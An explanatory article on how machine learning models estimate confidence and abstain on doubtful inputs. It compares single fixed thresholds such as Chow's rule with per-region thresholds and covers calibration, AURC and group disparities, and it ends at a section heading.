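# Self-monitoring models and fixed confidence thresholds: how a model can detect doubtful inputs and change its response

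## Confidence, abstention and two kinds of difficult input

A machine learning model normally returns an answer for every input, including inputs on which it is likely to be wrong. An image classifier that has learned ten kinds of object will sort a photograph of an eleventh kind into one of the ten, and a language model will often produce a fluent reply to a question about which it has no information. To keep a system from acting on such answers, engineers have to estimate how likely each one is to be right and decide what happens when the estimate is low. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace this idea to 1970, when Chow and Hellman were studying classifiers that could decline to answer. Chow's rule for when to decline is still a starting point for the theory.

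A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". The simplest method is a static threshold, where each answer gets a confidence score and the model abstains if the score is below a cut-off fixed in advance. A self-monitoring model estimates whether it is likely to fail on each input and changes its response accordingly. Researchers disagree about how much self-monitoring adds to a well-chosen threshold.

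### From probabilities to a confidence score

A confidence score is a number, computed for each prediction, that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Classifiers supply one almost for free. A neural network that chooses among K classes ends in K raw numbers, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

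The model predicts the class with the largest p, and that p is the usual confidence score. For example, a digit classifier that assigns 0.92 to "7" and spreads the remaining 0.08 over the other nine digits predicts "7" with a confidence of 0.92.

A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the question comes with a fixed list of answers, a confidence score can be computed much as it is for a classifier. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) describes the method for multiple-choice tests. For each option, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. A softmax then converts these totals into probabilities. The option with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability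 is the confidence.

Every extra token multiplies an option's likelihood by another probability below one, so long options tend to lose to short ones. Phalod also tests a version that divides each option's total log-probability by its number of tokens, which can change the confidence considerably. Suppose option A has two tokens with probability 0.5 each and option B has one token with probability 0.2. Without the adjustment, A scores 0.25 against B's 0.2, and the confidence in A is 0.56. With the adjustment, A scores 0.5 against 0.2, and the confidence in A rises to 0.71.

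Other ways to estimate a model's confidence include asking the model to state it, sampling several answers and counting how often the most common one appears, and showing the model its own answer and reading off the probability it gives to the word "True". *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares these methods with scores built from label likelihoods, using eleven open-weight models and five text-classification datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. It evaluates them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; random scores would get 0.5. The likelihood scores averaged 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and sampling.

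Confidence is harder to measure for free-form text because there is no list of options to divide the probability among. The likelihood of a text also differs from the chance that its answer is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) explains that in mathematical problems, once a chain of reasoning has gone wrong, the tokens of the wrong final answer may be highly probable given the faulty steps before them.

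### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. In the standard example, if a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measures departures from this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network was close to calibrated. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

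Such measurements need held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training, because a network usually looks more reliable on examples it was trained on than it will be on new ones. Setting a threshold also requires held-out data. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) say the usual way to make a model answer 80% of inputs is to score a held-out set and put the cut-off at the 20th percentile of the scores.

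A calibrated score can still be useless. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. For a threshold to work, the score must rank inputs well by how likely the model is to answer them correctly.

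Confidence scores can be well calibrated in practice and still do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model score its own answers, nearly all of them to reading-comprehension questions. The scores had an expected calibration error of only 0.07, but they took just eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, and a cut-off of 0.5 let through almost every answer, including the wrong ones. They also trained a linear classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. Its calibration error was about three times as high, at 0.22, but at the same cut-off 95% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 76% of all the correct answers. The study used one model and mostly one dataset, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Ranking still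 matters more than calibration in general, because rescaling the scores without changing their order can fix poor calibration but not poor ranking.

### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

Two quantities describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. Risk is the share of the answered inputs on which it is wrong (much of the literature writes "selective risk"). For n labelled inputs, a score g and a threshold τ,

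$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i)\ge\tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i)\ge\tau \text{ and the answer is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : g(x_i)\ge\tau\}}.$$

Raising τ lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if more confident predictions are more often correct. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for instance, the system keeps the most confident fraction of its predictions and defers the rest. Almost any system can reduce its risk by answering less, so for a fair comparison, two methods should be compared at matched coverage, where both answer the same share of inputs.

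Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots this curve for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with the largest softmax probability as the confidence score. The risk was about 0.29 when the classifier answered on all 10,000 test images, and about 0.06 when it answered only on the half with the highest scores. If the score had ranked every error below every correct answer, the risk would have been zero at any coverage up to 0.71.

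The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the average of the risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage. Suppose five answers are sorted from most to least confident, and the third and fifth are wrong. The risks after one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is about 0.20. A perfect ordering of the same answers, with both errors last, would have an AURC of 0.13. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that a random ordering has, on average, the overall error rate at every level of coverage. Its expected AURC in this example is therefore 0.40.

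A known defect of AURC is that it weighs a confident mistake very heavily, because the model has answered almost nothing else at that point. Moving the error in third place up to first, with the other answers kept in order, raises the AURC from 0.20 to 0.50, which is worse than random. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this and propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all n inputs instead of by the answered ones. On their measure, the same move raises the area from 0.16 to 0.24. Replacing AURC with this measure changed how confidence scores ranked against each other on five of their six datasets. AURC remains more common, and a small difference in it between two methods may be due to a few confident errors. It also falls when the underlying model becomes more accurate, so a lower AURC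 does not by itself mean a better confidence score.

### Ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs

An input may be doubtful for different reasons. An ambiguous input resembles the training data but has more than one plausible answer, while an out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection", and list several sources of novelty, including broken sensors, deliberately misleading examples, and drift (gradual change in the data after training).

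Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a test that contains both kinds of difficult input. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added images that each blend two digits. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a network makes these by compressing each image into a short code, then decoding a point partway between the codes of two digits into a shape that could be either. A figure halfway between a 4 and a 9 is an ambiguous input, and more training data won't settle which digit it is. For out-of-distribution inputs, they showed the digit classifier pictures of clothing. None of the ten digits is the right answer for a pair of trousers, but more training data could teach a model to recognise it.

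The researchers then measured the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has an equal share. Entropy was rightly high for the blended digits. For the clothing it was arbitrary, and the same picture might get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data. Softmax has to divide a total of one among the ten digits whatever the picture shows, and training does not determine how to divide it for a picture of trousers. The density of training examples around the input in the network's internal representation did separate clothing from digits, provided that the researchers constrained the representation suitably during training, but it could not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones. Tiny grey images are an easy setting, but one number may not capture both kinds of difficulty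 in other settings either.

The two kinds of difficult input don't cover every error. Cook and Song note that doubt mostly comes from ambiguity in text classification, but from missing knowledge in question answering. A plainly worded question about an obscure treaty has one correct answer and looks like thousands of other questions, yet a language model may still get it wrong. Conversely, a pedestrian detector might work well in snow even though its training images included none. For this reason, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) separates out-of-distribution detection, which looks for unknown inputs, from performance monitoring, which estimates the model's accuracy on each input, known or not.

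### The parts of self-monitoring, and what "static" means

Self-monitoring has four parts: knowledge of past failures, a detector, a decision rule and an intervention. In its fullest form, the knowledge is a map, learned from labelled data, of the regions of inputs where the model tends to be right or wrong. The detector examines the current input, or the model's answer to it, and estimates how doubtful the case is. The decision rule uses that estimate to choose what the system does next. This intervention might be abstaining, retrieving information or passing the case on.

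All four appear in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a safety-engineering manual. It requires a log of the model's erroneous outputs, and one of its examples is a self-driving car whose pedestrian-detection model is suitable only for daylight. The car monitors the light level and hands control back to the driver when it drops below a predefined threshold. The log is the knowledge of failures, the light sensor is the detector, the threshold is the decision rule and the handover is the intervention. An engineer could have picked the threshold without consulting any log, so the example may not include a map in the strict sense, which has to come from labelled cases.

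A fixed threshold on a confidence score is a simpler version of the same scheme. Traub and colleagues describe selective classification as a classifier, a scoring function and a rejection threshold. The scoring function detects doubtful inputs, the threshold determines which ones to reject, and rejection is the only intervention. The only knowledge of past failures comes from whatever held-out data was used to set the threshold. The difference between a fixed threshold and self-monitoring is therefore partly one of degree.

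A threshold can be fixed in three independent ways. It may be the same for all inputs, so that an answer needs a score of 0.8 whether the image is sharp or blurred; local thresholds instead vary by region of inputs. It may also be the same over time. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used for calibration and the data met later come from the same distribution, which drift can make false. If the model is recalibrated but the old cut-off is kept, the same score need not mean what it did before. The Pap smear study calibrated its model separately in each of five rounds of testing, and notes that pooling the resulting scores can shift the AURC appreciably. The threshold may also always trigger the same response. The system that Alves and Vermeersch propose sends every answer below the cut-off to a human reviewer, whatever the cause of the doubt, although Ruggieri and Pugnana list other possible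 responses: abstaining, switching to another model, or telling the user how uncertain the answer is. A hospital could re-estimate its cut-off every month and still apply it to all patients alike and refer every doubtful scan to the same radiologist.

There are three main positions on what a system needs to handle doubtful inputs. The first is that a single threshold on a good confidence score is enough. The second is that the system needs a map of where the model succeeds and fails, and should treat each input according to the region it falls in. The third is that the model should learn to judge for itself when to abstain, which is the aim of abstention training for language models.

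## The case for a single fixed threshold

The argument for a single threshold starts from a calculation by C. K. Chow, who worked on automatic character recognition. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the best rule for declining to answer in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the rule's error rate to how often it abstains.

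### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If the model's answer to an input has probability p of being right, then answering costs 1 − p on average, and abstaining costs d. The model should therefore abstain when

$$1 - p > d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - d.$$

With d = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8. An answer with p = 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1, half the loss from abstaining, so the model should give it. An answer with p = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3, so the model should abstain. At exactly 0.8, both choices have the same expected loss. The loss of 1 for a mistake only sets the unit, so if a mistake costs a laboratory $500 and a second opinion costs $100, d is again 0.2. With only two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model should never abstain if d is above 0.5.

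The total loss is the sum of the losses on each input, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss on every input also gives the lowest expected total. This choice doesn't depend on the kind of input. For example, a scanner that reads printed characters may make more mistakes on blurred ones, but p already includes the effect of blur. Answering at p = 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.15 whether the character is blurred or sharp. A stricter threshold of 0.9 for blurred characters would increase the expected total, because the scanner would abstain, at a loss of 0.2, on characters where answering has an expected loss between 0.1 and 0.2.

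This argument requires p to be right for each individual input. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) distinguishes this condition from ordinary calibration, which only has to hold on average. Suppose half the characters that score 0.8 have a true probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.65. The score is calibrated on average, but with d = 0.2 the scanner should answer the first half and abstain on the second. If the softmax score is right for every input, no other score can do better.

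The rule as stated also treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, by Franc, Prusa and Voracek, gives the general version, in which the model abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds d, the loss from abstaining. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed tumour has a loss of 10 and d is 0.2. If a scan has a 3% chance of showing a tumour, calling it healthy has an expected loss of 0.3, so the model should refer the scan even though "healthy" is 97% likely to be right. The model still uses a single cut-off, but applies it to expected loss instead of p.

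### Target risk and target coverage

Few operators can put a number on how bad an abstention is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad the handover is compared with a mistake. Operators may find it easier to set a target, either the highest coverage that keeps risk below some level or the lowest risk at some minimum coverage.

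Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule has the same form in all three cases: answer if the expected loss is below a cut-off and abstain if it is above. Inputs exactly at the cut-off may have to be decided at random to hit the target exactly, but ties are rare when scores vary continuously. For a coverage target, one cut-off is enough. If a system used a lenient cut-off in one region and a strict one in another, it could answer inputs in the first region that it was less likely to get right than inputs it refused in the second. Swapping equal numbers of these inputs would lower the risk without changing coverage.

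Suppose the inputs fall into five groups of equal size, with error probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%. At d = 0.2, the model answers the first four groups and abstains on the last, which gives 80% coverage and an average risk of 4.25% on the inputs it answers. Asking instead for the lowest risk at 80% coverage, or the highest coverage at 4.25% risk, gives the same decisions. The model can answer the fourth group despite its 10% error probability because the target applies to the average, and the easier groups bring the average down. If an operator with a target risk of 5% refused every input with more than a 5% chance of error, coverage would fall to 60%, even though answering the fourth group would still meet the target.

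An operator who sets a target risk or coverage can find the cut-off from data, so the score only needs to rank the inputs correctly. An operator who instead sets a penalty d can use 1 − d as the cut-off only if the score is on the right scale.

Chow pointed out in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. As the cut-off on error probability rises past a value t, the model starts to answer the inputs whose error probability is t, and a fraction t of those answers will be wrong. Adding up the wrong answers for every value of t up to the cut-off gives the total error rate. In the example, each of the four answered groups is a fifth of the inputs, so wrong answers make up 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.10) = 3.4% of all inputs, or 4.25% of the answered ones. An operator with correct probabilities could therefore calculate the error rate without labelled cases.

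### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

An operator who does not trust the probabilities has to check the threshold against labelled cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv show how to do this for any trained classifier and any score. Take one threshold and a held-out sample, and suppose that the model accepts m of the cases and gets k of them wrong. An upper bound b on the true error rate, with confidence 1 − δ, is the solution of

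$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^m = δ, which gives b = 0.0099 for m = 300 and δ = 0.05. A model with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 accepted cases. So if a model makes none, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 1%. With three errors, the bound would rise to about 2.6%.

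This works for a threshold chosen beforehand. An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same sample and keeps the most convenient one may pick one that passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm corrects for this. It sorts the held-out cases by score and tests a threshold in the middle, then moves to a looser one if the bound meets the target risk or a stricter one if it doesn't, halving the range each time. This takes about log₂ n steps for n held-out cases, and the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps to keep the chance of any bound failing below δ. With 5,000 held-out cases there are 13 steps, and the correction raises the number of accepted cases without an error needed for a 1% bound at 95% confidence from 300 to about 550.

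Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-100 but with ten classes, using a network that classified 93.5% of the images correctly. They used the softmax score, set a target risk of 1% and allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the guarantee would fail. On separate test images, the network answered 79% of the time, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, they could guarantee a 2% error rate while the network answered for almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

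The guarantee holds however bad the score is. A poor score lowers coverage, because the algorithm has to refuse many good answers to exclude the bad ones. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It also applies only to the average over all accepted cases, so errors may still cluster in one kind of input.

### One number to audit and adjust

A single threshold is also easy to check. Anyone with a few hundred labelled cases can repeat the calculation above and see whether the system meets its target. Separate guarantees for separate regions need far more data. With 20 regions, a 1% bound in each would take 300 error-free accepted cases per region, or 6,000 in all, before any correction for making 20 tests. A single threshold needs less data because it gives no guarantee about any particular region.

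Engineers can add a threshold to an existing model. Hendrickx and colleagues contrast this with building the reject option into the model, which requires detailed knowledge of the model and may require a new learning algorithm. They also warn that an added rejector depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure.

An operator can also move the threshold after deployment without retraining the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe the ideal as a classifier with a "dial" for the error rate. Sometimes the operator has to set the threshold by workload instead. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* considers systems whose bottleneck is how fast someone can process the rejected inputs. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) simulates such a case, with a budget of about 400 referrals a month. Each month the threshold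 moves to the 2,400th highest uncertainty score of the previous six months, the level that would have produced an average of 400 referrals a month over that period. The calculation needs only the scores, not labels. Within each month, the same threshold applies to every file.

### When the probabilities are wrong

One objection is that the true value of p is unknown. The softmax score only estimates it, and Guo and colleagues found that a deep network's confidence can be well above its accuracy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

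Overconfidence does little harm if it is uniform. If a stated 0.95 always means a true probability of 0.8, the operator can learn this from held-out data and set the cut-off at 0.95. A single cut-off becomes a problem when the model is more overconfident on some inputs than on others. Suppose the scanner gives a blurred character a score of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, and a sharp character a score of 0.75 when the true probability is 0.85. With d = 0.2, it should answer the sharp one and abstain on the blurred one. No single cut-off on these scores can do that, because any cut-off low enough to accept the sharp character also accepts the blurred one.

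Defenders of the single threshold reply that the engineer should repair the score. Once the scores are corrected to 0.7 and 0.85, a cut-off of 0.8 works again. Separate thresholds can always be replaced by one in this way. If a system uses a threshold t₁ for blurred characters and t₂ for sharp ones, an engineer can subtract t₁ from the score of every blurred character and t₂ from the score of every sharp one, then accept whatever comes out at zero or above. The decisions stay the same, with zero as the only threshold. But someone still has to find out that the model's scores for blurred characters are too high, and the reply gives no method for doing so. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) emphasise in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a rescaling can't help if it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

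### How good the softmax score is, and how to improve it

The repair may not help much if the ordinary softmax score already ranks inputs well. The best-known evidence that it does comes from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022). Four research communities had been developing ways to detect a classifier's mistakes, but each used its own tests, and they had rarely compared their methods. Jaeger and colleagues ran the methods through the same tests on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, microscope images of tissue and house numbers, and compared them by AURC. The tests covered familiar images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

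No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this range. ConfidNet, for example, predicts errors using an added part of the network that learns to estimate the probability the network gives to the true class. On familiar wildlife photographs, its AURC (lower is better) was 0.143, against 0.062 for the plain softmax score. On the tissue images it beat softmax, with 0.005 against 0.010, so the ranking of methods can depend heavily on the dataset. Methods designed for out-of-distribution detection beat the baselines mainly when the new classes were unrelated to the task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

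One of the softmax baselines in this comparison averages 50 runs of the network with randomly chosen parts switched off, which takes 50 times more computation than the plain score. But Jaeger and colleagues also found that common practice had been putting softmax at a disadvantage. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, many very confident predictions round to exactly 1, so their order is lost. For one accurate network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Some published improvements over softmax may therefore have been due to this rounding error.

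Newer comparisons have more mixed results. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the idea that a trustworthy prediction should survive small changes to the image. They applied six mild changes, such as a two-degree rotation and a slight blur, and scored each prediction by how often the class stayed the same and how much the confidence moved. For networks with frozen features, this consistency score had an average AUROC of 0.82 on unmodified data, against 0.88 for softmax, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. They also proved that a change can flip a prediction only if it moves the network's raw outputs enough to close the gap between the top two classes. Consistency adds little because softmax confidence already reflects that gap, and the size of the movement was almost useless for telling right predictions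 from wrong ones with the same gap. Consistency did help when something had corrupted the confidence itself. It separated clean images from images an attacker had slightly altered to fool the network with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax did worse than chance, at 0.37.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 kinds of changed input. In the detailed averages they report for three networks, only one of the 18 earlier alternatives to softmax beat it on any network. Their own score, CANARY, beat it on all three. CANARY stores the internal representations of training images that the network classified correctly. For a new image, it takes the part of the representation outside the main directions of variation and measures its distance from the stored representations of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the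 softmax score.

CANARY's gain over softmax depended on how well softmax already ranked predictions. Shin and Kim measured excess AURC, which is AURC minus the value for a perfect ordering. CANARY reduced it from 0.0875 to 0.0780 on the network where softmax ranked worst, but only from 0.0582 to 0.0578 on the one where it ranked best. An operator can use ordinary validation data to estimate how well softmax ranks predictions on their own network before working on a better score.

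In other settings, the softmax score is much easier to improve on. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, used CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. On ImageNet, the softmax score had an AURC of 0.091. Using the gap between the two largest raw outputs, which takes no extra computation, lowered it to 0.048. Kalita and Singh found almost no difference between the gap and the softmax score, but their datasets had at most ten classes. With a thousand classes, the softmax score also depends on how much probability goes to the 998 classes outside the top two, which may explain the discrepancy.

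Heng and Soh then added a second measure, of whether an image lies closer to training images that the model classified correctly or to ones it got wrong. The combination lowered the AURC to 0.040. On Amazon reviews, their best score lowered the AURC only slightly, from 0.122 with softmax to 0.119.

Heng and Soh's score and CANARY both apply one cut-off to all inputs, as defenders of a fixed threshold recommend. Both also use a record of where the model was right, and Heng and Soh's includes where it was wrong. Such a record is close to what the defenders' opponents call a map. It needs labels to be useful. With about one labelled image per class, Heng and Soh's combined score did no better than the gap alone, and most of the improvement came only when they used at least a tenth of the labelled data.

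## The case for mapping where the model succeeds and fails

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read 1,000 X-rays, 800 from a new scanner (region A) and 200 from an old one (region B). The model gives each answer a confidence score of either 0.9 or 0.7. From earlier, labelled X-rays, the hospital knows how often the model is right for each scanner and score:

| Region | Score | Inputs | Share right | Errors |
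|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 600 | 95% | 30 |
| A | 0.7 | 200 | 85% | 30 |
| B | 0.9 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| B | 0.7 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.8 on the score, the model answers 700 X-rays and gets 70 wrong, a risk of 10%. If the hospital instead lets the model answer only where the measured accuracy for that scanner and score is at least 0.8, the model answers everything from the new scanner and nothing from the old one. It then gives 800 answers with 60 errors, a risk of 7.5%. With a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, the total penalty falls from 130 to 100. No other threshold on the score would lower the penalty, because answering everything gives 150 and answering nothing gives 200.

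The rule based on measured accuracy also has a lower risk at the same coverage. To answer 800 X-rays using the score alone, the model would have to add 100 of the 300 that score 0.7. It would have to pick them at random, and about 27 would be wrong. The total would be about 97 errors, a risk of 12%.

An ordinary calibration test would not reveal the problem, because the scores are too low for the new scanner and too high for the old one, and these errors nearly cancel. Of the 700 answers scored 0.9, 90% are right, and of the 300 scored 0.7, 73% are right, so the expected calibration error is only 0.01. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses the limitations of overall calibration to motivate multicalibration, a stronger requirement that scores be calibrated within each of many subgroups.

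The four accuracies in the table are a small map of where the model succeeds and fails. Defenders of the fixed threshold could reach the same decisions with a single cut-off of 0.8, but they would still need the map to correct the scores first.

### A separate threshold for each region

The simplest way to use a map is to give each region its own threshold. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, work out how to choose these thresholds for classifiers that store a few representative points, called prototypes, each with a class label. A new input gets the label of the nearest prototype. The inputs nearest to a given prototype form its cell, and the cells together cover the whole space of inputs. For most of their classifiers, the confidence score is

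$$r(x) = \frac{d^- - d^+}{d^- + d^+},$$

where d⁺ is the distance from x to the nearest prototype and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. An input at distance 1 from its own prototype and 3 from the nearest rival scores 0.5, and an input halfway between them scores 0. The system abstains if r(x) is below θⱼ, the threshold for the cell that contains x.

One of their artificial datasets shows why a single threshold can fail. It has five clusters of points in a row, with very different widths. The second has a standard deviation of 20 and the third has one of 0.5. Points in the third cluster lie so close together that only a high threshold would catch the doubtful ones, but that threshold would reject most of the second cluster.

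Raising a threshold rejects some errors but also some right answers. The best set of thresholds rejects the most errors for the number of right answers an operator is prepared to lose. The thresholds must be chosen together, not separately for each cell. In an example with three cells, giving up one right answer in each cell rejects 9 errors, while giving up three right answers in the third cell and none elsewhere rejects 25.

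Trying every combination of thresholds takes too long when there are many cells, so Fischer and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds up the solution one cell at a time. Let Eⱼ(i) be the number of errors rejected in cell j if the threshold there loses i right answers, and let Bⱼ(n) be the most errors that the first j cells can reject for a loss of n right answers. Their method amounts to calculating

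$$B_j(n) = \max_{0\le i\le n}\bigl[\,B_{j-1}(n-i) + E_j(i)\,\bigr].$$

At each step, the algorithm tries every way of dividing the n lost answers between the new cell and the earlier ones, using the best results it has already stored for the earlier cells. This finds the best thresholds for the labelled data, but the running time grows with the square of the number of examples.

Their faster, greedy algorithm starts with thresholds that lose no right answers, then repeatedly raises the threshold in whichever cell offers the largest immediate gain. Looking only one step ahead could miss larger gains. In the three-cell example, losing one right answer in the third cell rejects only one extra error, no better than in the first two cells, but losing three rejects 19 extra errors. So the algorithm also checks the gain from taking all the losses in one cell. Its running time grows in proportion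 to the number of examples, and in the experiments its thresholds were nearly as good as the exact ones.

The benefit of separate thresholds depended on the classifier. On the five clusters, they greatly improved two simple classifiers that measure distance in the same way everywhere. A more flexible classifier, which learns a separate measure of distance for each prototype, matched the theoretical optimum with either one threshold or several. The results on real data were similar. On small patches of outdoor photographs, separate thresholds clearly helped the simpler classifiers. On urine tests from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, they barely helped until the system was rejecting more than 10% of cases.

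In these results, separate thresholds help when the score's scale differs between regions, but a better model can remove that difference and make them unnecessary. The main experiments used only one prototype per class, so the regions were the predicted classes. These experiments didn't test a finer map, such as one that separates old scanners from new ones within a class.

### When abstaining more makes a group worse

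A stricter threshold normally makes the remaining answers more accurate overall, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that this doesn't hold in every region. In each of their five datasets, some feature usually goes with the right answer without causing it. In one set of chest X-rays, for instance, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, the usual treatment. A model can learn to rely on the tube and then miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. These patients matter most clinically, since they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

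Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by the true label and the misleading feature, trained ordinary classifiers, and raised the threshold on the softmax score. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. They then looked at the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention:

- On CelebA, where the task is to tell hair colour from photographs and the misleading feature is gender, accuracy in this group fell as the model abstained more.
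- On the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage dropped from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Their explanation uses the margin of an answer, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. (Confidence here runs from zero upwards, with zero meaning that a two-class model is undecided.) At a threshold τ, the model abstains on every input with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy of the remaining answers is

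$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}.$$

Raising the threshold removes answers from the middle of the distribution, so accuracy depends on how many remain in each tail. If a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, 84% of its answers are right without abstention. At τ = 1, the right tail contains 50% of the group and the left tail 2%, so accuracy rises to 96%. In a second group with the same spread but a mean of −0.5, only 31% of answers are right without abstention. At τ = 1, the right tail contains 7% of this group and the left tail 31%, so accuracy falls to 18%. If the second group is small, overall accuracy still rises.

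Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the margins are symmetric about their mean and meet a shape condition that normal distributions satisfy. Then raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy in any group where the model is initially right at least half the time, and steadily lowers accuracy in any group where the model is initially right less than half the time. The result fits CelebA, where the model was wrong on most of the worst group. It doesn't cover the X-rays or the birds, where accuracy in the worst group started above 50% but the group had a long tail of confident errors.

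A group can also fall further behind others even when its accuracy rises. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that had the same numbers of right and wrong answers, distributed randomly across groups. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group, so the threshold was widening the gap between groups. A more recent clinical study, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), found a similar failure in models that diagnose several conditions. Abstention could make performance much worse because the models were often uncertain about correct answers and confident in wrong ones, especially for rarer conditions.

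These findings are strong evidence that an average can hide a region where the confidence score is misleading, but weaker evidence that a system needs a map of such regions while it is running. Jones and colleagues also trained models with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. With these models, a single threshold improved accuracy in every group. The training required group labels, so someone still had to find the groups, but the finished model did not need to know which group an input belonged to.

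A system also could not use a map based on these groups directly, because a group such as "patients with fluid but no chest tube" is defined partly by the true diagnosis, which the model is supposed to predict. The system could only look up regions defined by what it can observe, such as "no tube visible, and the model predicts no fluid". That region would contain the dangerous errors along with many healthy patients, so whether to abstain there would depend on the proportion of each.

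### Correcting the score within groups

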